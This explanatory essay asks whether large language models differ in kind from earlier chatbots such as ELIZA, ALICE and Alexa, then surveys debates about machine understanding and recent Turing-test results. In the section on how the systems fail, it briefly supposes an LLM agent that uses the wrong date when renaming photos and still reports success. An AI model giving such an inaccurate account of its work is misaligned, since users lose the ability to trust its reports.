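# Are large language models a different kind of tool from earlier chatbots, and how can that be tested?

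## What were earlier chatbots, and how does a language model work differently?

A chatbot is a program that people use by typing or speaking to it in ordinary language. ELIZA, which most histories count as the first, dates from the mid-1960s. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa brought chatbots to phones and homes in the 2010s. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, most new chatbots have run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next.

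The claim at issue is that an LLM is a different kind of tool from those earlier programs because it can do whole classes of tasks that they could not do at all. The opposing view is that it does the same things more fluently. Knowing how the programs work suggests where to look for a difference, but it does not settle the question.

Programs called "chatbots" can work very differently. *ChatGPT and Chat History* (Grudin, 2023) divides them by purpose. Intelligent assistants such as Siri and Alexa cover many subjects shallowly and finish in one to three exchanges. Task-focused chatbots, such as the Domino's pizza bot, handle a single job in depth and take three to seven. What Grudin calls virtual companions, including both ELIZA and ChatGPT, will talk about anything for tens or hundreds of exchanges. This grouping makes sense as a description of how long people talk to the programs, but ELIZA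 and ChatGPT have almost nothing in common internally.

The word "chatbot" describes an interface. *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology* (Figueroa-Torres, 2025) notes that computer scientists apply it to any program that holds a conversation, whatever technique the program uses. OpenAI already had a language model, GPT-3, and needed a way for people to use it. According to Berry's *The Limits of Computation*, the company settled on the chatbot format for the 2022 launch. The same sort of model can also run behind a code editor or a search box. Comparing LLMs with earlier chatbots therefore means comparing the techniques behind the interface, and there were at least four of those before LLMs.

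### ELIZA's keywords and templates

Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA as a platform for research on how people and machines converse and did not intend to invent the chatbot. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program worked, hoping that readers would stop finding it magical.

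ELIZA is a general program for matching and rearranging text that reads its rules from a separate file, called the script. Anyone can edit the script without changing the program, and there were versions in Welsh and German. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who follows Carl Rogers's approach and mostly repeats the patient's words back as questions.

A script lists keywords. Under each keyword stand decomposition templates, which cut a sentence into pieces, and under each template stand reassembly rules, which build a reply from the pieces. Suppose the user types "You are very helpful." The program then goes through these steps:

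1. It scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word. "You" is a keyword, and the script also says to replace it with "I", so the text becomes "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the first template under "you", which is (0 I REMIND YOU OF 0). The zeros stand for any number of words, including none. The template does not fit.
3. It tries the next one, (0 I ARE 0). This fits, and cuts the text into four pieces: an empty one, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
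4. It takes the first reassembly rule under that template, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4), puts in the fourth piece, and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".
5. It records which rule it used. The next sentence of the same form gets the next rule on the list, which begins "Does it please you to believe".

Nothing here depends on what the fourth piece means. "Very tall" or a string of nonsense would go into the same place.

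When a sentence contains several keywords, the program responds to the one with the highest rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because he thought people who talk about everybody usually have somebody specific in mind. The program therefore asks who in particular the user is thinking of, whereas a rule for "I" would have repeated the sentence back.

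When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints either a stock remark from its script, such as "Please go on", or a reply it stored earlier. It stores these replies in a queue, adding a reworked copy of the user's sentence when "my" is the highest-ranking keyword. Near the end of the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA takes a reply from the queue that seems insightful, asking whether that has anything to do with the user's boyfriend making them come there, which the user had mentioned near the start. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen, 2024) identifies this queue and the cycling through replies as the two devices by which earlier parts of a conversation can affect ELIZA's answer.

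ELIZA was deliberately given the role of a therapist because a therapist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient will assume the question has a purpose, whereas a travel agent's customer would not. Many people credited the program with far more understanding than its rules justified, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect.

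There is good evidence that the rules produce the conversation. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers found original code in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running again after some sixty years. Using the 1966 script, the program followed the published dialogue in all but two places. The recovered version lacks some of the rule types in that script.

To make ELIZA do something new, someone has to write more script. Weizenbaum called this a kind of programming and advised building a script gradually, by trying it out. The largest keyword dictionary attempted by 1966 had about 50 entries. Friedman and colleagues cite a proof that the ELIZA framework is Turing complete, meaning that a suitable script could compute anything that any computer can. But what ELIZA could do in principle is a poor basis for comparing it with a language model, because a person would still have to write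 the script. To make ELIZA work out someone's taxes, for example, a person would have to write a tax program as an ELIZA script.

### More patterns

The obvious way to improve ELIZA was to write more rules, and Richard Wallace took this approach with ALICE, which he began in 1995. Wallace's *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.* counts about 200 units of knowledge in ELIZA and roughly 41,000 in ALICE. Each unit, which Wallace called a category, pairs a pattern to match against the user's input with a template for the reply. McNeal and Newyear, writing for librarians who might want to build such a bot, give a simple example in which the pattern is WHAT ARE YOUR HOURS and the template gives the opening times.

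Patterns may contain wildcards, and a template may pass the input on to another pattern. A category for DO YOU KNOW WHO * IS can reduce the question to WHO IS *, so the author needs to store the facts about a person such as Socrates only once. A category can also depend on the bot's previous line, so "Yes" gets one reply after "Do you like movies?" and another elsewhere. Wallace found that the bot needed little more memory than this, since in most casual conversation each reply depends only on the remark just before it.

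Wallace argued that a finite list would be enough. A small number of inputs make up a large share of what people type to a bot, so an author who answers the most common ones first can quickly cover much of the conversation. In 2002 he told Slashdot that almost everything people say to ALICE falls into about 45,000 categories. The argument has some merit for small talk. ALICE was named the "most human computer" in 2000 and 2001 at the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges try to tell programs from people, although no program in the contest had ever ranked above the humans.

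But ALICE can match an input to a category without doing what the user asked. Its broadest patterns lead to what Wallace describes as noncommittal replies, and a request for a poem about a particular wedding would get one of these. The program logs inputs that have no complete match and passes them to a person, the "botmaster", who writes new replies, starting with the most frequent inputs. More than 500 volunteers contributed to ALICE in this or other ways. Covering the most common requests like this takes little effort, but it is never worth the botmaster's time to write a reply for a request that only one person will ever make, and a great deal of useful work consists of such requests.

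### Intents and slots

Siri appeared in 2011, followed by Alexa and Google's assistant. These assistants had to carry out tasks as well as talk. They sorted each request into one of a fixed list of purposes, called "intents", pulled out the details, called "slots", and ran an action that a programmer had written beforehand.

Amazon lets outside developers extend Alexa with add-ons called skills, so its manuals describe in detail how the system works. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* uses a trip planner as its running example. When a user asks for a trip from Seattle to Portland on Friday, Alexa turns the speech into text and matches it to an intent named PlanMyTrip. It fills the slot fromCity with "Seattle" and toCity with "Portland", and converts "Friday" into a calendar date for the slot travelDate. Alexa then sends the intent and slot values to the developer's own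 online service, which might save the trip to a list, and which returns a sentence for Alexa to speak.

The developer has to provide nearly all of that. Amazon's *Create Intents, Utterances, and Slots* gives an example of a single intent with a name, five slots, a type for each slot, and a dozen sample phrasings, from "plan a trip" to "I'd like to fly out of" a given city. If the skill needs to ask for missing details or reject impossible answers, the developer writes those questions and validation rules too. The developer also writes the code that carries out the request. A skill can have at most 250 intents.

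This design was more flexible than ALICE's about wording, because Alexa learns from the sample phrasings and can recognise wordings that are not among them. However someone phrases a request, though, it can only lead to an action already on the list.

Alexa used to try to match everything a user said to one of the skill's intents, so an unrelated remark could trigger an unrelated action. *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests* (Jeffress, 2018) announced Amazon's remedy, an extra intent that catches such remarks. The developer can attach a message that explains what the skill does and suggests something to say. This reply is more honest than "Please go on", but it still doesn't do what the user asked.

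Facebook in effect tested how much the exceptions matter with M, an assistant inside its Messenger app, announced in August 2015, that would make purchases, arrange travel and book restaurants. According to Grudin, people working behind the scenes completed the tasks whenever something unusual came up, and Facebook hoped to collect those cases and automate them one by one, but there were too many. Facebook released M to a small number of users in 2017 and shut it down in January 2018. Other companies' bots did little better, and 70 per cent of the chatbots on Messenger reportedly could not answer simple questions. M is the best evidence that the method limited these systems, because Facebook had money, engineers and a stream of real examples and still could not keep up with the special cases.

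The method works well when requests vary little. Setting an alarm, for example, needs a time and has one right outcome. The tasks Grudin lists as what the assistants ended up doing (music, weather, jokes, alarms, some household devices) are mostly of this kind.

### Bots that learned their replies

All these systems relied on people to write the replies or the actions. Cleverbot, released in 1997, instead took its replies from a billion pairs of questions and answers collected from humans. It looked for the stored question closest to the new one and returned its answer. Later chatbots used neural networks to compose replies. Figueroa-Torres highlights a 2015 study by Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, whose chatbot generated its responses after learning from film subtitles. A network like this builds a sentence word by word, so it can respond to remarks that nobody has made before and that no botmaster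 has prepared for.

The social bots of the following years combined learned and handwritten parts in different proportions. Microsoft took its bot Tay offline in 2016 after 16 hours because organised groups of users had got it to produce offensive messages. Its successor, Zo, lasted two and a half years and had over a million users. Grudin reports that Zo retained nothing about a user from one day to the next and needed constantly growing lists of forbidden phrases and staff to watch it around the clock. With learned replies, developers no longer had to write each line, but they did have to police what the bots said.

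By 2020, the distinction between chatbots and LLMs was becoming less clear. Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot were networks with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), built on the same general design as today's language models. But their developers intended them for conversation and trained them largely on social media exchanges. Such a network learns to produce a plausible next turn in a chat, so if asked to do a piece of work, it would tend to reply with a remark about the work instead of doing it.

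### What an LLM does

An LLM also produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given all the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token; a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token in real text more probable, by minimising the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens xₜ of the training text. That text includes books, websites, manuals, forum posts and a lot of code, so predicting it well takes much more than knowing how people make small talk. For instance, keeping track of the variables defined in earlier lines of a program helps to predict the next line.

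Friedman and colleagues generated artificial ELIZA conversations, with single letters in place of words, and trained small Transformers, the type of network used in LLMs, to predict ELIZA's replies. They did not give the networks ELIZA's rules. The networks soon picked the right rule almost every time in nearly all kinds of turn, but they made more mistakes when they had to copy a long stretch of the user's input exactly, which the original program always does correctly. Learning from examples removes the need to write the rules, but the system is no longer guaranteed to follow them.

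A network that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use. It may continue a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. After this training, it treats a request as an instruction to follow.

A later stage of training, now central for programming and mathematics, is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The developer supplies a problem and a test, such as a program to write and the results it must produce. The model attempts the problem many times, and training makes attempts like the ones that pass the test more likely. Nobody has to write the solution, so the model can learn methods that no one demonstrated.

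An LLM by itself only produces text. To make it act, developers run it as an agent, inside a loop. The model writes a command, such as an instruction to open a file or run a test. An ordinary program carries out the command and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there and may write another command. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit the developer set. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and all three can run as agents.

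### One request, two systems

Someone might have a folder of holiday photos with names like IMG_2041 and ask for a script that renames them by date.

An intent-based assistant turns the sentence into text and compares it with its intents. None of them covers renaming files, so the request goes to the fallback or triggers whichever intent it resembles. A developer could add a RenameFiles intent, with slots for the folder and the date format, a dozen sample phrasings, and code that does the renaming. ALICE could have done something similar, since its templates can run commands on the computer. In both cases the developer writes the script the user wanted, and the assistant only starts it. If the user wants the date each picture was taken, but the code uses the date the file last changed, the developer has to write that too.

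An LLM treats the request as the beginning of a text and continues it, rather than consulting a list. The continuation is a short program that reads each file's date, builds a new name and renames the file. In a plain chat window, the user must copy the program out and run it. As an agent, the model can list the folder first, identify the files as photographs, and write code that looks up the date stored inside each image. A trial run might show that eleven pictures share a date and would get the same name. That result is added to the text, and the model then adds a number to each name and tries again. The model can do this even if the company that made it never considered the task of renaming photographs.

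Adding an ability to an intent-based assistant takes a developer hours or days, while the user waits. With an LLM, the user can often add one by writing a sentence. Part of the effort has moved to training, which is so expensive for a leading model that only a few companies attempt it. If a model lacks a skill altogether, rewording the request won't supply it. Connecting a model to an airline's booking system or a thermostat also takes a developer, who must write the tool and a description of when to use it. This work is much like writing an intent, and it is one reason the old system did not disappear entirely when Amazon rebuilt Alexa on language models.

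The two systems also fail differently. The intent-based assistant can find that a request matches no intent, and then it stops or tells the user. An LLM can decline a request or ask a question, but nothing in the mechanism forces it to when the request is beyond its ability, because it can always generate another token. In the photograph example, it could use the wrong date and report success, and the user would have to open the folder to find the mistake.

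## Why do "intelligence" and "understanding" not settle the matter?

People who know how a language model works still disagree about whether it is anything new. One may say that a program that predicts the next token cannot understand a request, so it is no different in kind from ELIZA, only more grammatical. Another may say that a program that writes a working script for a folder of photographs has plainly understood what the user wanted. Yet they might agree about every line of the script and about whether it runs.

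"Intelligence" and "understanding" do not settle the matter, largely because each word has several meanings and a system can satisfy one but not another.

### What people mean by "understand"

*Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, distinguishes four ideas of understanding that people tend to conflate. The first is that the system contains a good model of the thing in question, as an engineer might have a picture of how a bridge bears its load. The second is the ability to get the right results over a wide range of cases, by whatever method. The third requires the right kind of history, often called grounding. On this view, the word "strawberry" in a system's output refers to strawberries only if a chain of causes connects the system to real ones, and philosophers disagree about whether reading text by people who have eaten strawberries is enough. The fourth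 requires experience, so someone who has never grieved does not fully understand grief. People use "intelligence" in similarly varied ways, and some also reserve it for processes that resemble human thought.

Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite list of measurements and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes the distance from d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, ignoring air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 per cent. One scientist says LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects because it scores higher. A colleague says EQUATION does, because its formula captures how distance depends on time. Both are right about what the programs do. Someone who only needs the distances can ignore the argument and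 use LOOK-UP for the times on its list and EQUATION for the rest.

### Turing, Searle and a submarine

The mathematician Alan Turing argued in 1950 that it was dangerous to approach the question "can machines think?" through the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think", because the answer would then depend on something like an opinion poll, which he called absurd (Rapaport, 2026, *Has AI Succeeded?*). He asked instead whether a computer could pass for a person when a judge exchanges typed messages with the computer and a real person. Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", though he expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without anyone objecting.

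Turing was right to replace a question that nobody knew how to answer with one that a trial could decide. His new question is a poor one for comparing tools, though, since hardly anyone needs a program to pass for a person.

The best-known argument on the other side is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in messages in Chinese. The person looks up the symbols, follows the steps and passes back other symbols that are excellent answers, but still doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running a program also only follows rules for handling symbols, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. Many critics reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise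 the book and would still not understand Chinese.

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, in *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, calls this argument circular, because an observer would judge from the person's behaviour that they do know Chinese. That seems unfair to Searle, since the person in the room could tell the observer in English that the symbols mean nothing to them.

Whether or not Searle is right, he assumes from the start that the room's answers are excellent. A company that received a letter in Chinese could send it to the room and get a good reply. His conclusion would apply equally to a room with ELIZA's script, which would produce a few stock questions. Because his conclusion about understanding is the same for both rooms, it can't be used to show that they are equally useful.

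Edsger Dijkstra, another computer scientist, remarked in 1984 that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, though this doesn't mean submarines are bad at crossing oceans. Meyer makes the same point by noting that an Airbus doesn't fly if flying means flapping wings. The comparison is convincing to people who care about what a machine can do, but would be less so to people who study how it does it, as a biologist studies swimming.

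When people ask whether "it" understands, the answer may also depend on what "it" refers to. Rapaport cites the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who distinguishes the language model itself, which assigns probabilities to tokens, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT. A bare model that continues a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour with "Burundi" has no way to look at a map, whereas an agent with a search tool can look at one and correct itself. Someone could reasonably say that the agent found something out but not that the model did. Two people can therefore disagree about "ChatGPT" only because one means the model and the other means the system.

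### Asking the researchers

Turing thought a poll about these words absurd, but researchers have since run such polls. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language. In the survey, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 67 per cent agreed if the model could also learn from images and other data. The researchers deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should.

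On the text-only question, 61 per cent of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31 per cent in Europe. Some of that gap may come from different expectations about future models. But researchers on both continents were reading about the same systems, so a gap that large probably comes partly from differences in how they use the word "understand".

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, got complete survey answers from 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29 per cent agreed that current LLM systems were intelligent, but when asked which qualities the systems lacked, 36 per cent chose understanding and 63 per cent chose consciousness. At least about a third of respondents therefore denied that LLMs were intelligent without listing understanding as missing,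 so the two words can't mean the same thing to them.

The same survey asked respondents which animals and machines on a list were intelligent. More chose LLM chatbots than any other artificial system, including earlier chatbots such as customer-support bots, but fewer chose LLMs than chose ants. This ranking is hard to interpret because ants and LLMs have such different abilities. Højer and colleagues also found that 62 per cent of respondents thought no existing test measures intelligence adequately.

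Both surveys came before the models of 2026, and opinion may well have shifted since then. A new poll would show how many people had changed their minds, but not whether they had changed their view of the models or their definition of the word.

### The argument of 2026

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen (a different Chen from the one above), Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all of the University of California San Diego. They concluded that, by reasonable standards, some AI systems already have general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they began with a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They also argued that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour and should judge machines the same way.

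Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes the three levels of evidence used in the comment. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The middle level is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and solutions to PhD-level problems in several subjects. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans ever achieve. According to the comment, the leading models have reached the lower two levels.

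Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, replied on Daily Nous with an old objection that an enormous look-up table could contain a suitable answer to everything anyone might type, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. When another reader asked whether any performance could persuade him that a machine was intelligent, Maudlin answered that output alone could not. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) similarly argues that people built LLMs and know the principle on which they operate, and that this principle is enough to explain what the models do without bringing in intelligence, but that no such explanation is available for human behaviour.

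Other replies criticized the definition. Daniel Story pointed out that it refers to the tasks humans can do, some of which involve moving a body. The comment had dismissed demands for a body as a bias towards humans, but its own definition was built around humans. Will Conner thought that a generally intelligent system should be able to form new goals in response to new situations, and that the comment discussed this too briefly.

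Meyer's essay, by contrast, argues that if the tools give every sign of intelligence, anyone who denies it should propose an experiment with clear criteria that people pass and the tools fail. This is a reasonable demand about abilities. But it wouldn't persuade Maudlin, who is concerned with how the systems produce their output and has said that no output would decide the question for him.

The philosopher Brian Leiter put the same question to readers of his blog, Leiter Reports, in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, which drew 51 responses. Several contain claims that can be checked. Leiter himself argued that judges sometimes decide cases partly for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on those opinions will decide cases as a law student would. Another contributor reported that models could draw a possum but misplaced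 the labels for its body parts. Someone who works on computer vision replied that engineers would probably fix this within one to three years. Another contributor saw no reason to expect original proofs from LLMs, but AI has since produced proofs for open mathematical problems.

Checking where the labels on a possum point doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Elsewhere in the thread, one contributor says that it makes no sense to call LLMs intelligent, but that they mimic thinking well enough to be useful for certain tasks. Another calls them intelligent and asks who cares if they have no semantic understanding. The two disagree about intelligence but might well buy the same software. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) finds fault with some details of the *Nature* comment but ends up regarding the question itself as the bigger problem.

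### How to tell whether a dispute is about words

*Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, retells a classic example that William James gave in 1907. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk. A man walks round the tree, but the squirrel moves too and keeps the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel turns as he walks. People who disagree about the answer have nothing left to argue about once they distinguish the two meanings.

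Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. To find out whether it does, he recommends getting rid of the word:

1. Both sides stop using the disputed term.
2. They look for a sentence without that term which they still disagree about, and which was part of what they were arguing over.
3. If they find one, they have a real disagreement and can argue about that. If they can't find one, the dispute was only about the word.

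Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, recommended much the same thing in 2008. He called it "taboo your words", after the party game in which players describe something without saying its name.

Replacing a disputed word helps only if the new wording is less open to dispute. The researchers whom Højer and colleagues surveyed mostly agreed that intelligence involves generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, but people can argue just as long about whether an LLM "reasons". They then have to replace that word too, until they reach something like "gets the right answer to problems of this kind that were not in its training data". But Chalmers thinks that some concepts may be so basic that no other words will express them, and conscious experience is a plausible candidate. A disagreement about it may be real even if the two sides can't restate it in other words.

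### "It's just ELIZA with more data"

This sentence contains neither "intelligence" nor "understanding", but it uses "just" for much the same purpose. Someone who can't use any of the three words will need to say something longer, and they might mean several different things.

- *An LLM has no more inner experience than ELIZA had.* This may be true. A person who thinks LLMs are a new kind of tool can accept it, since renaming photographs doesn't require any.
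- *An LLM works in the same way as ELIZA.* This is false. ELIZA applies rules that a person wrote, and giving it more data would do nothing, because it doesn't learn from data. Even ALICE, the nearest thing to a bigger ELIZA, still needed people to write its replies.
- *People credit both programs with more than they can do.* They often do. But this is a fact about the people, and they can overrate a powerful tool as easily as a weak one.
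- *An LLM sounds better but gets nothing done that the older programs couldn't.* Here the two sides really do disagree, and without any of the forbidden words.

The remaining dispute is roughly whether an LLM can produce something useful when given a request that no developer prepared for, where an earlier chatbot would not. The LLM would have to do so often and cheaply enough to be worth using. The two sides can find out by giving both systems such requests.

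### Four bad arguments

Even if LLMs understand nothing at all, they could still be more useful than ELIZA. The *Nature* comment itself gives the pocket calculator as an example of something that lacks general intelligence but is superhuman at arithmetic, and shopkeepers used calculators without first settling whether they understood numbers. A lack of understanding might cause particular kinds of failure, but anyone who believes this can predict which tasks the failures should appear on.

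Usefulness doesn't prove understanding either. An atlas index links Paris to France without understanding geography, which answers Meyer's question of how a system that completes "The capital of France is" could fail to understand geographical connections. Chen and colleagues describe a model trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well without having a good inner model of the streets, since the map implied by its predictions contained impossible ones. They make a similar point about the American bar exam. A high mark is good evidence about a law student because students who earn one usually have other knowledge and skills that the exam doesn't test directly, but a model could earn the same mark without them.

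Seeming intelligent also doesn't make a program useful. When ELIZA answered "Bullies" by bringing up the boyfriend, it seemed perceptive, but it didn't do any work for anyone. Rapaport distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly chat with a system, from incredulous ones, who probe it. Someone who accepts the AI summary at the top of a Google search without looking further is judging credulously, and a wrong summary can read just as well as a right one. Conversely, a voice assistant that sets an alarm is useful even though it doesn't seem intelligent.

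A simple system can be a powerful tool, contrary to the last of these arguments, which is that a system that only predicts the next token must be weak because what it does is so simple. EQUATION is one line long and handles any length of time, while LOOK-UP needs a longer list for every new case. Also, "predicts the next token" describes the task the network was trained on, not what it has to compute to do that task well. Chen and colleagues mention a language model trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers who examined the inside of the network could recover the state of the board, though nobody had programmed the rules into it. Vannacci may be right that the known mechanism explains everything an LLM does, but a chess program's known mechanism also explains everything it does, and a player who knows exactly how the program searches for moves can still lose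 to it.

### What the words are good for

A critic could accept all this and still object that the words help us make predictions. When a teacher says that a pupil understands fractions, the teacher is predicting how the pupil will do on new problems. Chen and colleagues observe that AI researchers use the word this way too. These researchers rarely care about the particular questions in a benchmark, and treat the score as evidence of a more general ability. On this view, without a word for that ability, we would have only a list of results and no reason to expect anything about the next task.

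Philosophers have a further reason to resist the charge that this dispute is merely verbal. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers usually take care over what they mean. Millière (2026) traces the disputes about LLMs to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) suggests that if LLMs think at all, they probably do so purely by association, without the rationality that some philosophers require of thinking. This is a substantive hypothesis about what goes on in the models, and it could be wrong.

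Sometimes the choice of word itself has consequences. Chalmers gives the examples of "murder" and "marriage", where a court's decision about what the word covers can change someone's life. Chen and colleagues suggest that whether a health service should let an AI system act as a therapist could depend on what people take it to understand about patients. One contributor to Leiter's thread thought that one of the most important reasons to care about the intelligence of LLMs was to decide whether they deserve moral consideration. How well they write scripts is largely irrelevant to that decision.

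These are good reasons to keep the words, and testing whether LLMs are a different kind of tool only requires setting the words aside while comparing what the systems get done. A critic who thinks that LLMs are limited by a lack of understanding can predict how they will do on some task and test the prediction. Critics who think that LLMs lack understanding in a sense that would never affect their output may also be right, and they can accept every result of the comparison.

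The drawback of setting the words aside is that a score on a hundred tasks isn't enough by itself to predict what will happen on the next one, while a good theory of what goes on inside the system might be. A user can work out from EQUATION's formula what to expect at times nobody has measured, which isn't possible from LOOK-UP's score of 83 per cent. Until someone has such a theory for LLMs, the only substitute is to keep trying them on work that nobody has given them before.

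## Can people tell by talking to it?

Most of the evidence from the past sixty years or so, starting with ELIZA, suggests that the impression a chatbot makes in conversation is a poor guide to what it can do, so more elaborate tests are needed. Talking to a chatbot is the easiest way to try it on something new, and most people who have an opinion about LLMs probably formed it by typing a few questions and noticing how clever the answers seemed.

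### The ELIZA effect

In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) writes that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. His 1966 paper on ELIZA reports that he had great difficulty convincing some other users that it was a machine. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users still felt close to the program after he had explained how it worked.

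Weizenbaum thought that users themselves supplied most of what impressed them. People assume that each reply has a purpose, as a patient does when a psychiatrist asks about boats. A strange reply can even raise their opinion of the speaker, because they think up a subtle reason for it. But if the replies become too hard to explain away, they may decide that the speaker isn't so clever. Weizenbaum found that ELIZA's answers quickly got worse when users stopped acting like patients, though a cooperative user might take some time to start doubting it.

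Weizenbaum argued in 1966 that ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding. This mattered because people were starting to base important decisions on computer output and had to judge how far to believe it. Ten years later he was more alarmed. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, quotes him as writing that short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

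These anecdotes don't show how many users were fooled. The Eliza Archaeology project also found several versions of the sample conversation in the archives, with signs that Weizenbaum tidied it up before publishing it. Nobody has established that the secretary was the "young lady" in that conversation, though many later writers assume she was.

Weizenbaum also responded to the effect by building a second ELIZA. He complained that the first kept up its illusion by hiding its misunderstandings, and that it could do very little except produce plausible replies. The second could calculate, and its script brought misunderstandings into the open. A user could type in the formulas for the areas of a circle and a sphere, say that a ball had a radius of 10, and ask for the ball's area. The program asked whether the ball was a circle and, when the user said no, whether it was a sphere. It then gave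 the right answer, about 1,257. This version was more useful than the first but would probably have seemed less human. If someone typed a sentence about the call of the sea, it would reply that it didn't understand, whereas the first ELIZA's therapist script might have produced something that sounded sympathetic.

### Contests and early experiments

Weizenbaum called his users' reactions a striking form of Turing's test and wondered how to make the experiment more rigorous. The best-known attempt was the Loebner Prize, a contest that ALICE won three times. Its organisers awarded smaller prizes each year but never the grand prize, which they had reserved for a program that robustly passed the test (Jones and Bergen, 2023, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*). The contest ended in 2020.

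LLMs revived interest in the Turing test. More than 1.5 million people played an online game in which they chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot and then guessed which it was. They identified the bots only 60 per cent of the time. The game included no weak program for comparison, so the low score may partly reflect players who weren't paying attention.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, included ELIZA in their online test. Each judge talked to one partner for up to five minutes. Judges thought ELIZA was human in 22 per cent of its conversations, compared with 20 per cent for the best version of GPT-3.5 and 50 per cent for the best version of GPT-4. They thought real people were human only 66 per cent of the time.

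### Turing's own version

Turing's version is harder for the machine because the judge talks to it and a person at the same time, can compare the two directly, and knows that exactly one is a machine. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

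Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge was trying to identify. Judges saw a split screen with two text conversations and had five minutes. They could send messages of at most 300 characters, one at a time, and the software delayed the machines' replies so that judges couldn't identify them by their speed. At the end, the judge picked who they thought was human and gave a reason. This produced 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

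The researchers gave the LLMs one of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, with its therapist script, served as a control. Judges guessing at random would have picked ELIZA as the human half the time.

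The table gives the percentage of games in which judges picked the machine as the human. The last column comes from a later experiment with longer games.

| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
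| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

When given the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 passed, meaning judges did no better than chance at identifying the human. Both groups of judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person.

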